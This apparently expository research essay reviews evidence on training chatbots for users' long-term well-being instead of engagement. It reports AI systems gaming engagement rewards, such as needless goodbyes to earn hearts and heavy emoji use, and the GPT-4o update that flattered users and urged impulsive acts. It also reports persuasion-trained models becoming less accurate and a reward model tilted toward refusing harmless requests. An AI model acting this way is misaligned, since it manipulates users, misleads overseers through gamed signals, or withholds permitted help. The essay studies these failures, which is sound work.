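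After the five days, however, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than before, the exception being the group whose AI had the survey profile. The study had no group without an AI, so the decline could have other causes, such as spending five days thinking about problems in their relationships. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. People whose AI had the survey profile ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than people whose AI knew nothing about them, and the difference for friends was in the same direction.

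Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an AI with a survey profile seems more like a machine, and so less like a substitute for a friend, than one that remembers yesterday's conversation. This is a guess made after seeing the result, which few people would have predicted from the transcripts. Their report covers attitudes but not well-being, so it doesn't show whether anyone was worse off. But they cite a related 2026 study by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that over time flattering AI makes human company feel harder and less satisfying.

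On the first day of the study, people whose AI had instructions to personalize its replies were less inclined to take its advice than people with the ordinary AI. This was true even in the memory group, where the AI had nothing to remember yet, so the wording of the instructions probably caused the difference. Luettgau's trial, in which personal information made people slightly more likely to follow advice, used different instructions. Evidence about "personalized AI" from one trial may therefore not apply to a product that personalizes replies differently.

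### Exercises chosen by psychologists

Expert knowledge did better in a trial with 2,922 people. In *Structured AI Dialogues Can Increase Happiness and Meaning in Life*, Schöne, Salecha and colleagues compared four chatbots with a control chatbot. Each of the four led users through a different exercise drawn from earlier psychological research: savoring a good experience, expressing gratitude to someone, reflecting on what gives their life meaning, or retelling their life as a hero's journey.

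All four improved mood, life satisfaction and sense of meaning, and reduced anxiety and depressed mood. People who started out very anxious or depressed benefited too. Participants also became more interested in seeing a human therapist.

The psychologists' expectations were right here, at least in the short term. The psychologists had an advantage over a counselor who rates an unfamiliar reply, because earlier studies had tested similar exercises on people. The result supports the idea that a counselor could base her scores on published trials, but it doesn't show whether she could have picked the best of the four.

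The gains followed a single conversation averaging 8 to 10 minutes, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Could AI Tools Actually Help Us Feel Better?*, an article by one of the researchers. They may not last, since in Luettgau's trial the lift from talking about a hobby was gone within two to three weeks. People who have just completed a gratitude exercise can also guess which answers the researchers hope for. Schöne and colleagues describe the benefits as short-term and warn that the results do not apply to all emotional support from AI. Their chatbots followed a fixed plan, whereas the brother in the debt example has his own problem and expects an answer.

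### Good answers that did not reach the user

Expert grading should be most reliable in medicine, where doctors can often agree on a right answer. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI that gives the right answers helps the public find them. Doctors wrote ten short cases, and 1,298 British adults each imagined having the symptoms. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine.

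| Task | AI alone, given the whole case | People using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used an AI did no better than the control group on either task. An expert who graded the models' own answers would have expected users to name the condition nearly every time, overestimating their success rate by about 60 percentage points.

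Participants did not get the full benefit of the AI's knowledge because they often left out important symptoms and did not always recognize the relevant condition among its suggestions. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures either.

This is evidence against grading an AI on complete, well-written cases. It is weaker evidence against using experts who read real conversations, because a doctor who knew the case could see that the user had never mentioned the stiff neck. A doctor who saw only the transcript would probably miss it too, because a reply can be correct for the symptoms the user typed but wrong for the ones he has.

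The three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully than a volunteer working from a written case, or might be too frightened to read a long reply carefully. The trial also scored decisions rather than recoveries. But a developer can measure within minutes whether a user chooses a pharmacy or an emergency room, and that choice depends on the user as well as the AI.

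### Harms that volunteers do not reveal

All these trials studied consenting adults, and most or all participants were paid. Luettgau's participants earned at least £12 an hour, and £18 for the follow-up, which helps explain why 95% returned. Akbulut's participants had to talk about an assigned subject each day. People in such studies may try harder, stay longer and follow more advice than people who use a chatbot outside a study.

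The researchers also rightly kept out the most dangerous conversations. Luettgau's grader blocked harmful messages, Cheng and colleagues steered participants toward relatively minor conflicts to avoid causing distress, and Kirk's team monitored participants throughout the month. No ethics board would let a researcher randomly assign suicidal people to an AI that encourages them, so trials like these can't measure the harm such an AI would do.

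Rare harms would be hard to find even without these protections. If a way of replying led to a disaster for one user in 10,000, a trial of 2,302 people would most likely contain no cases, but a product with 100 million users would have about 10,000. The harm might also take longer than four weeks to develop, as in the reported cases of users who lost touch with reality over months of conversation.

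## Deployed systems trained on what users did next

A company with millions of users can learn what people do after a reply from its existing records, without recruiting volunteers. These records show who keeps chatting, who leaves a heart and who comes back the next day. Several companies have trained AI models on such records and then tested the new versions on randomly chosen users. Although the records are observations rather than forecasts, they don't necessarily show whether a conversation helped, because a person can keep chatting without being any better off.

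### Hearts, longer chats and return visits

Chai runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company wanted more users to be active 30 days after their first conversation, but measuring the effect of a change on that takes a month. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues therefore trained a small reward model on signals that were available sooner (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). It learned to predict whether a user would keep chatting after a reply, and whether the user would press the button that asks for a different reply. They left the chatbot itself unchanged. It wrote four candidate replies each time, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest.

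The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back. The margins of error for day 30 are about 4.5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but a developer who judged the versions by conversation length alone would probably have picked the wrong one. Conversation length also depends on things other than the reply, since adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%. The researchers regarded engagement and entertainment as the purpose of such chatbots and did not measure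 whether users were better off.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's AI assistant on "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. They trained a reward model on a million replies, 100,000 of which had received a heart. Across ten versions of the assistant not trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

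They then trained the assistant on this score together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each version on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on the heart score | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score fell by 16%, and safety scores also fell. The assistant became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

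The farewells resulted from confounding. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which is also when the assistant says goodbye. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as others to have a heart in the training data, whether or not users liked the word itself. The assistant learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish several times, the most heavily trained version said goodbye each time. The 0.95 correlation did not reveal this problem because it came from models that had not yet learned to exploit the score.

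Meta relied less on user behavior when it trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. In week-long randomized tests, seven of the eight increased use. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people chatted and 19.4% in how much they used the characters if they used them at all. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions.

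The main reward came from trained annotators, who compared replies and chose the more engaging one. Meta used the behavior of real users mostly to test each new version, and gave it only a minor role in choosing examples for training. Nie and colleagues concluded that reward models built on user behavior were unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a good answer, so the score favors long answers over questions.
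- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different mix of positive and negative reactions, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the reply.
- A reaction may reflect the user's mood or earlier replies instead of the latest one.

Annotators' choices also had problems. The reward model scored version 12 higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons based on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% of comparisons based on internal conversations. When real users tried version 12, usage fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a sign that a model has learned to get high scores from the reward model rather than to please people.

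The reward models also went out of date quickly. When annotators chatted with the characters themselves, a reward model trained on their earlier choices predicted their later ones correctly 50% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Nie and colleagues do not report whether people who chatted more were better off. In Kirk's month-long trial, the more engaging models did not leave users in better emotional health.

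### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people were then using in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI, the update also included other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. If the brother in the debt example had asked it about his sister, it might well have told him to send the angry message.

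Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced model designers chat with each new version. Several disliked the change in tone and style, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified flattery as the problem, and the launch process had no test for it. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions because users had responded well. It later described this as "the wrong call".

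The update reached all users on Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

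OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It committed to blocking a launch over a model's behavior even if testers' impressions are the only evidence of a problem and the user tests look good. It also began adding tests for flattery to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

Expert judgment was a better guide than measured approval here, but this is a single case, and OpenAI does not report how often its testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they object to half of all updates, their unease about this one is weak evidence of good judgment. The testers were also judging the model's behavior rather than predicting its effects on users.

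Users' immediate approval misled OpenAI, so the episode is not evidence against asking users weeks later how they are doing. User feedback even helped expose the problem after the update's release. The earlier user test had relied on overall measures such as ratings and usage, and a flattering model can do well on those because people like it.

### Learning from complaints

When a reply disappoints users, they often explain why in their next message, which gives a developer more information than a thumbs-down. Two research projects have trained models on this kind of feedback using WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. Neither project released a model to the public and tracked how its users responded.

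Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that about 27% of users' messages asked for a better version of the previous reply, while only about 1% expressed praise. In one of their methods, a model rewrites the reply to address the user's complaint, then learns to prefer the rewrite to the original. It also receives a short description of the user's tastes, based on earlier conversations.

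An AI judge imitating the users preferred the trained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 54.9% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Ten human participants preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6% of comparisons. The AI judge's score rose by about 23 points when the researchers filtered the data, but by only 2.5 when they didn't. The filter used a separate reward model to discard poor examples, including rewrites that it scored below the original reply. Users' complaints were therefore useful mainly when the reward model checked whether following them had improved the reply.

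In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to judge how satisfied users were with 186,000 replies, based on the users' next messages, and trained a reward model on those judgments. On standard tests, it did about as well as reward models trained on comparisons by paid raters. With the same amount of data, it did better when the feedback came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues likewise found that feedback from 1,268 users was more useful than the same amount from 10. Drawing on many users is therefore an advantage over relying on a small panel of experts.

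Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had an AI model look for such complaints and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The table shows how these corrections affected the smaller of their two reward models.

| Test | Without the corrections | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous | 28.5% | 90.4% |
| Prefers a helpful reply when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

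The corrections made the reward model much safer but also more likely to favor refusals of harmless requests. A few hundred labels largely determined how it balanced safety against helpfulness, and those labels were based on a judgment about how an AI should behave, even where users disagreed.

Complaints also come before most consequences. If the brother answers the model's first draft with "make it firmer", training on his message will teach the model to write firmer drafts. He hasn't sent anything yet, so his complaint contains no information about how his sister will react.

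### When users return with regrets

Some users come back to a conversation after acting on it. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found above-average approval for potentially harmful replies in a separate sample of rated conversations.

An AI classifier first checked conversations for the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of the conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures are forecasts based on transcripts, like the counselor's 2 out of 7.

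Evidence that the harm had actually occurred was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of it. In another 0.018% (about 270 conversations), users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values. Many of them had sent messages drafted by the AI to partners, former partners or relatives, and then wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me".

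The true rates are probably higher, because users who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so. Even if they all did, regret would be a poor reward signal. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them, in some cases after losing money or damaging relationships, so a model trained to avoid expressions of regret could score well by keeping such users convinced of their false beliefs.

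Ordinary reward models may not prevent this either. Sharma and colleagues tested one trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with greater potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions.

### Clicks and changed opinions

Advertisers have a clearer measure of success than chatbot companies do, and a Meta experiment shows that training on it can work. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. The tool's first models learned to imitate good examples written by a larger AI model or by human contractors. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a new model on how often people had clicked on past ads.

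They built the reward model from cases in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same picture, title and intended audience. For each pair of texts, it learned to give a higher score to the one with more clicks per view. Comparing matched texts removes much of the confounding, since a popular product or a striking picture helps both equally. Some confounding may remain, because Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best instead of assigning them at random.

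The researchers also tried training a reward model to predict each ad's click rate directly, but it was worse at predicting which of two similar texts would do better, and training depends on that comparison.

For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or one trained only to imitate good examples. Advertisers with the new model got 6.7% more clicks per view, though the reported p-value of 0.03 implies that the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1% to 13%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests that they liked the model's output.

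This is close to a direct comparison between imitating what people consider good writing and learning from what readers did, and learning from readers worked better. But clicks were both the reward and the measure of success, and they served the advertisers rather than the people who saw the ads. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisers usually care more about sales than clicks, but the researchers considered sales too rare and noisy to train on. *RELATE* (2026), a later method for writing ads, includes the rate of sales or similar actions in its reward.

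Researchers have also trained AI to change people's opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models, and measured their opinions. They trained a reward model on such conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. As at Chai, the chatbot wrote several replies and sent the highest-scoring one. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. More than a third of the conversations' immediate effect remained a month later.

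The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This is a more serious problem than extra farewells because the participants really had changed their minds, so measuring their opinions better would not have revealed it. The reward depended only on how far people's opinions moved, not on whether they had good reasons to change them.

### Steps, pain and test scores

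Some health and teaching systems learn from outcomes much closer to the user's good. John Piette and colleagues (2022) tested one with 278 American patients who received ten weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy for chronic back pain. In the standard group, each patient had a weekly 45-minute call with a therapist. In the other group, a reinforcement learning program chose among a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call and a recorded message from the therapist. It learned from patients' daily reports, including how many steps they had taken and how much pain interfered with their lives.

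Six months after the start, 37% of the patients in the second group had a meaningful reduction in disability, compared with 19% in the standard group, even though their therapists had spent less than half as much time on them. The trial doesn't show how much of this difference came from the program's choices, since the daily reporting may have helped as well. The program could learn something useful from a small number of patients because it had only three options, while a chatbot can write an almost unlimited number of replies.

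Teaching programs have used a similar approach to decide which exercise or example a student should see next. *Where's the Reward?* (Shayan Doroudi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of such programs and found that in more than half, the sequence chosen by reinforcement learning worked significantly better than the alternatives. The approach was most successful when researchers used theories of how people learn to limit the program's options, and students' results then helped to choose among them.

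## Making a reward out of follow-up data: noise, bias and delay

The back-pain program received daily reports from its patients. A chatbot company that surveys users three weeks after a conversation gets one score per person, and a bad week at work may have affected that score more than anything the chatbot wrote. With enough answers, the company can average out this noise. But more answers don't help if the people who reply aren't typical of users or the survey measures the wrong thing. The company may also have replaced the model before the results come in.

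### How many answers a company needs

Suppose a company randomly gives users one of two kinds of reply and measures their well-being three weeks later. Let $d$ be the true difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs this many answers in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages, 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and adding 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%. Detecting a difference of 0.2 requires 392 people per group, and detecting 0.05 requires about 6,280.

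Real differences between kinds of reply may often be as small as the one in Luettgau's trial, where giving the AI personal information raised users' well-being by 0.05. A company that gets a million survey answers a month could use them to test about 80 differences of this size, whereas Meta trained its reward model for heart reactions on a million separate replies. Surveys can therefore show whether a chatbot's habit of asking for the other side of a story helps people, but not whether one particular reply helped.

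The company needs fewer answers if it asks the same questions before the conversation. If people's scores before and after have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier score removes about half of the variation in the later scores, so 200 people per group are as informative as 392 would be without the adjustment.

To choose between two signals, however, a company doesn't have to prove that a difference exists. It only needs to know which signal gives the better estimate. Suppose experts typically misjudge the difference between two replies by $b$ standard deviations, so that their mean squared error is $b^2$. An estimate from $n$ users per reply has a mean squared error of $2/n$. Outcomes are therefore the better guide when

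$$n > \frac{2}{b^2}$$

| Size, in standard deviations | Users per reply needed to detect a difference this large | Users per reply needed to match experts whose error is this large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 800 |

With 200 users per reply, a true difference of 0.1 would pass the significance test only about one time in six. Even so, the survey would be as accurate as experts who are typically off by 0.1. Averaging the survey and expert estimates would halve the mean squared error if their errors are unrelated.

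The calculation assumes that the company assigns replies at random, that everyone answers, and that the survey measures what matters. $b$ is the error that remains after the company has averaged a panel of experts, so hiring more of them won't reduce it. Vivalt's test of AI forecasts gives an idea of its size. GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021, and outcomes from about 95 people per group would match that accuracy. But a few large misses raise that average. If $b$ were the model's median error of 0.053, matching it would take about 710 people per group.

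### Who answers, and whether the answers are true

If the survey also has a bias, $c$, its mean squared error becomes $c^2 + 2/n$, which is lower than the experts' only when $n > 2/(b^2 - c^2)$. With $b$ at 0.1 and $c$ at 0.08, that takes about 560 users per reply instead of 200. If $c$ is as large as $b$, the survey's error stays higher than the experts' however many users answer.

Nonresponse can be one source of bias. Suppose replies A and B each leave 60 of 100 users on good terms with their families and 40 on bad terms. Half of the users on good terms answer the survey, whichever reply they got. Of the users on bad terms, 40% answer after reply B but only 10% after reply A, because reply A left them angry with the company. Among those who answer, 30 of 34 are on good terms after reply A (88%) and 30 of 46 after reply B (65%), although the replies were equally good. Randomly assigning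 the replies can't prevent this, because the difference in who answers arises after the assignment.

The company could at least tell from the unequal response rates, 34% and 46%, that its data might be biased. It could then pay a random tenth of the people who hadn't responded to answer, and count each of their answers ten times.

Another problem with a survey inside the app is that it reaches only people who come back. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, summarize a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. They warn that short experiments can include too many highly active users and miss people who don't open the product during the test. The missing people may include both users who solved their problem and users who gave up.

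People who do answer may describe themselves inaccurately. *When AI Colludes* (Tahseen, 2026) explains how psychiatrists handle this. Patients may play down symptoms to avoid compulsory detention or exaggerate distress to get a controlled drug, so psychiatrists check each patient's account against what they observe, what others report, the usual course of the illness and what the patient stands to gain. Tahseen argues that AI developers need similar checks on their training data, but offers no experiment to show how much these would help.

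When the company compares two replies, an inaccurate follow-up answer matters most if the reply caused the inaccuracy. A user who always exaggerates will do so after either reply, so the effect of exaggeration cancels out over many users. But if reply A convinces the brother that he handled the loan perfectly, he may report a better relationship than his sister would. Besides asking about events instead of impressions, the company could check a small sample of answers with relatives who agree to take part.

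Careless or inconsistent answers add noise rather than bias. If only 70% of the variation in a questionnaire's scores reflects real differences between people, the sample needed rises from 392 to 560 people per group.

### Comparing replies that different users received

When a company doesn't assign replies at random, confounding can mislead it, as with the therapists who praised clients who were already improving. This is easier to correct for with a chatbot than with a therapist. A language model's words are sampled partly at random, so two users who typed exactly the same thing could get different replies by chance. Any other reason for the difference is in the model's input, which the company has, whereas nobody has a full record of what a therapist noticed in a client's face.

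No two long conversations are identical, so an analyst has to decide which ones are similar enough to compare. Generating two replies to the same message and choosing at random which one to send is safer, but the company has to be willing to send either.

Follow-up data is also scarce for replies the model rarely sends. If it sends a certain kind of reply 1% of the time, the company needs about 39,200 answered surveys to get 392 for that kind. If the model never sends it, the company gets none. A reward model will still score such a reply by its resemblance to others, and if that score is too high, training may reinforce the reply. The company could test the reply on some users, but experts would first have to judge whether it is safe to send, because there are no outcomes for it yet.

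### When cost stood in for health

A company can measure an outcome accurately for every user and still train on the wrong outcome. The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programs that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The programs were meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year.

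The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with a middling score, care cost $5,147 on average for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. For the same number of illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year, partly because they faced more obstacles to getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were. In a simulation that removed the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

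Experts did little to correct the error. Doctors reviewed many of the patients and could consider their records. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the program had picked at random among patients with the same scores. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Changing the outcome that the algorithm predicted helped much more. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the same kind of data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. According to Chicago Booth Review, the manufacturer confirmed the problem in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an algorithm that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

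*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes this as a well-known case of label bias, in which the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one that matters. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it measured distress by therapy appointments. Users who can't afford a therapist would appear to be doing well, and a reward model trained on that data would give high scores to whatever the chatbot had told them.

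### Results that arrive too late

OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, so a three-week survey would have produced its first results after the model was gone. A simulated outcome is available sooner but includes the simulator's mistakes. Old survey results can still be useful, since a finding that angry late-night messages damage families probably holds for the next model too. A reward model's exact scores may carry over less well, because Meta's reward models quickly went out of date.

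It is also hard to tell which replies contributed to a late result. If one of thirty replies caused a quarrel, the whole conversation gets a low score on the survey, and simple reinforcement learning makes all thirty replies less likely. Similar harmless replies will also appear in conversations that went well, so the error averages out, but only with far more data.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) studies this problem with AI agents that run a business. A customer who receives an incomplete delivery may reduce their orders weeks later, after the agent has made many other decisions. The agent's choices also affect what it can learn. If it runs out of stock, the sales records don't show what customers would have bought. Similarly, a chatbot that drives people away gets no follow-up data on how they are doing.

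### Predicting a later outcome from earlier ones

Medical researchers often measure whether a tumor shrinks because they can't wait years to see who survives. Such an early measurement is called a proxy, or surrogate, outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several proxies into one estimate of a long-term effect. Applied to the debt example, the method would work like this:

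1. The company takes older records in which it knows both how users were doing after two days and how they were doing after three months. It fits a formula that predicts the three-month result from the two-day measurements.
2. It randomly gives new users reply A or reply B, and takes the two-day measurements.
3. It uses the formula to predict each new user's three-month result. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

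In symbols, with early measurements $S$, background facts $X$ and the later outcome $Y$, the surrogate index is

$$\mu(s,x) = E[\,Y \mid S=s,\ X=x\,]$$

Suppose older records show that siblings who talked within two days rate their relationship 1.5 points higher after three months, and that each extra point of calm predicts another 0.2 points. Compared with reply A, reply B raises the share who talk by 20 percentage points but lowers calm by half a point. The estimated effect of choosing reply B is 0.20 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20 points. Calm alone would have favored reply A. (All of these figures are invented.)

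Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training program from the 1980s. Researchers had followed its participants for nine years. In Riverside, where a random draw decided who could join, the program raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's later results and tried to recover this figure from its early results and from records of 13,725 people in three other places.

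| Early results used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First 18 months | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 3 years | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's benefit faded, so its early effect was larger than its long-term one. The index was far too low after three months but almost exactly right after 18 months.

The method depends on surrogacy, the condition that the reply affects the later outcome only through the early measurements. Once you know how a user was doing after two days, also knowing which reply he got must not improve your prediction of how he will be doing after three months. A company can't test this without following at least some users for the full three months. Athey and colleagues could test it because they had all nine years of data, and the condition clearly failed when they used nine months or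 less of early results.

Failures of surrogacy can be deadly. After a heart attack, patients with extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and certain drugs suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs had reduced the extra beats, which were the proxy, but they also affected survival in a way that the proxy did not capture.

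Surrogacy can also fail when something influences both the early and the later outcome. People with a lot of free time chat more this week and are more likely to still be using the app next year, so old records exaggerate how much extra chatting keeps people using the app. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the index could then predict a gain from a change that increases engagement now but reduces retention later. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for such hidden influences.

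The older records must also be comparable with the new experiment, and training on the index makes this less likely. In an example from Athey and colleagues, clicks predict purchases as long as advertisements are informative, but stop predicting them when advertisers switch to clickbait. In another, from Sigerson and colleagues, activity on day 7 has predicted activity on day 60, but a team can raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without creating the habit that activity used to reflect. A model trained to make users calm after two days might similarly learn to calm them in ways that do nothing for their families.

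### How often early results mislead

Online platforms have compared early and later results more often than anyone else. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict results after 63 days. The predictions and the actual results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a change had a clear effect, and in which direction. About 79% of the changes had no clear effect after 63 days, which made a high rate of agreement easier to reach. Of the changes that a team relying on the early data would have approved, 79% also passed the later test. The team would have missed 35% of the changes that passed the later test, but would not have approved any that turned out to be clearly harmful.

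The comparison was fairly easy because the outcome was an average over all 63 days, including the first 14. By contrast, a user's calm after two days isn't part of his relationship with his sister three months later.

The experts at Sigerson's workshop largely agreed that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time, but they listed content quality among the exceptions. Facebook removed some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. Flattery may resemble clickbait, since people like it at first. These experiments measured activity rather than well-being, so they can't show how often early and later effects on people's lives differ.

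Even so, predicting the later outcome with a surrogate index can work much better than training on an early outcome. *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) tested this with revenue over 18 months. A policy based directly on the first one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat existing practice, but estimates from the surrogate index soon became indistinguishable from the true long-term effect.

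### Learning while the results come in

Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will still be listening to 60 days later, but it can't wait 60 days to evaluate each new podcast. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for the ones it chooses. The program uses complete records of older podcasts to learn how listening in the first days predicts listening over 60 days. It then updates its estimate for each new podcast, and the uncertainty of that estimate, every day. To make a recommendation, it draws a plausible value for each podcast from these estimates and picks the podcast with the highest value, so it still tries podcasts with uncertain estimates.

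The researchers compared four programs in simulations based on real listening data. One used only whether people returned the next day, and kept making poor choices. Another waited for the full 60 days of data and did about as badly until then. The program that updated its estimates daily did almost as well as a hypothetical one that had all 60 days of data immediately. When the researchers replaced one podcast every day, waiting for full results never helped, because new podcasts kept arriving before the program had learned about the earlier ones. A chatbot company that keeps replacing its models is in a similar position.

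Spotify tested the method in a two-month randomized trial and now uses it for hundreds of millions of listeners. But without the older records, the program did no better than the one that waited. Spotify also sees what people listen to each day without asking them, whereas a chatbot company may learn nothing about the brother between the conversation and the survey.

### From single replies to whole conversations

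Anderson and colleagues propose three training signals for long-term well-being, which require different amounts of resources. Their example is a user who keeps asking whether someone's mixed signals mean romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it over weeks can keep the user from facing the truth, and rating each reply separately would not penalize that repetition.

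The easiest signal to collect is a set of markers that a rater can check in each reply: whether it helps the user live with uncertainty, invites another person's perspective, and offers comfort without endorsing the user's view. Psychological research links such behavior to well-being, but Anderson and colleagues say researchers still need to check the markers against outcomes.

A more expensive signal is a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out from its first part. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) uses a related method for AI agents, with a model that estimates an agent's chance of completing its task from the steps so far. The change in the prediction after each reply can then serve as that reply's reward. Here is an invented conversation with the brother:

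| Point in the conversation | Predicted chance of peace | Change |
|---|---|---|
| He asks about the loan | 60% | – |
| The model asks what the two agreed | 65% | +5 |
| It drafts an angry message | 45% | −20 |
| It suggests waiting until morning | 55% | +10 |
| Three weeks later, they are at peace | 100% | +45 |

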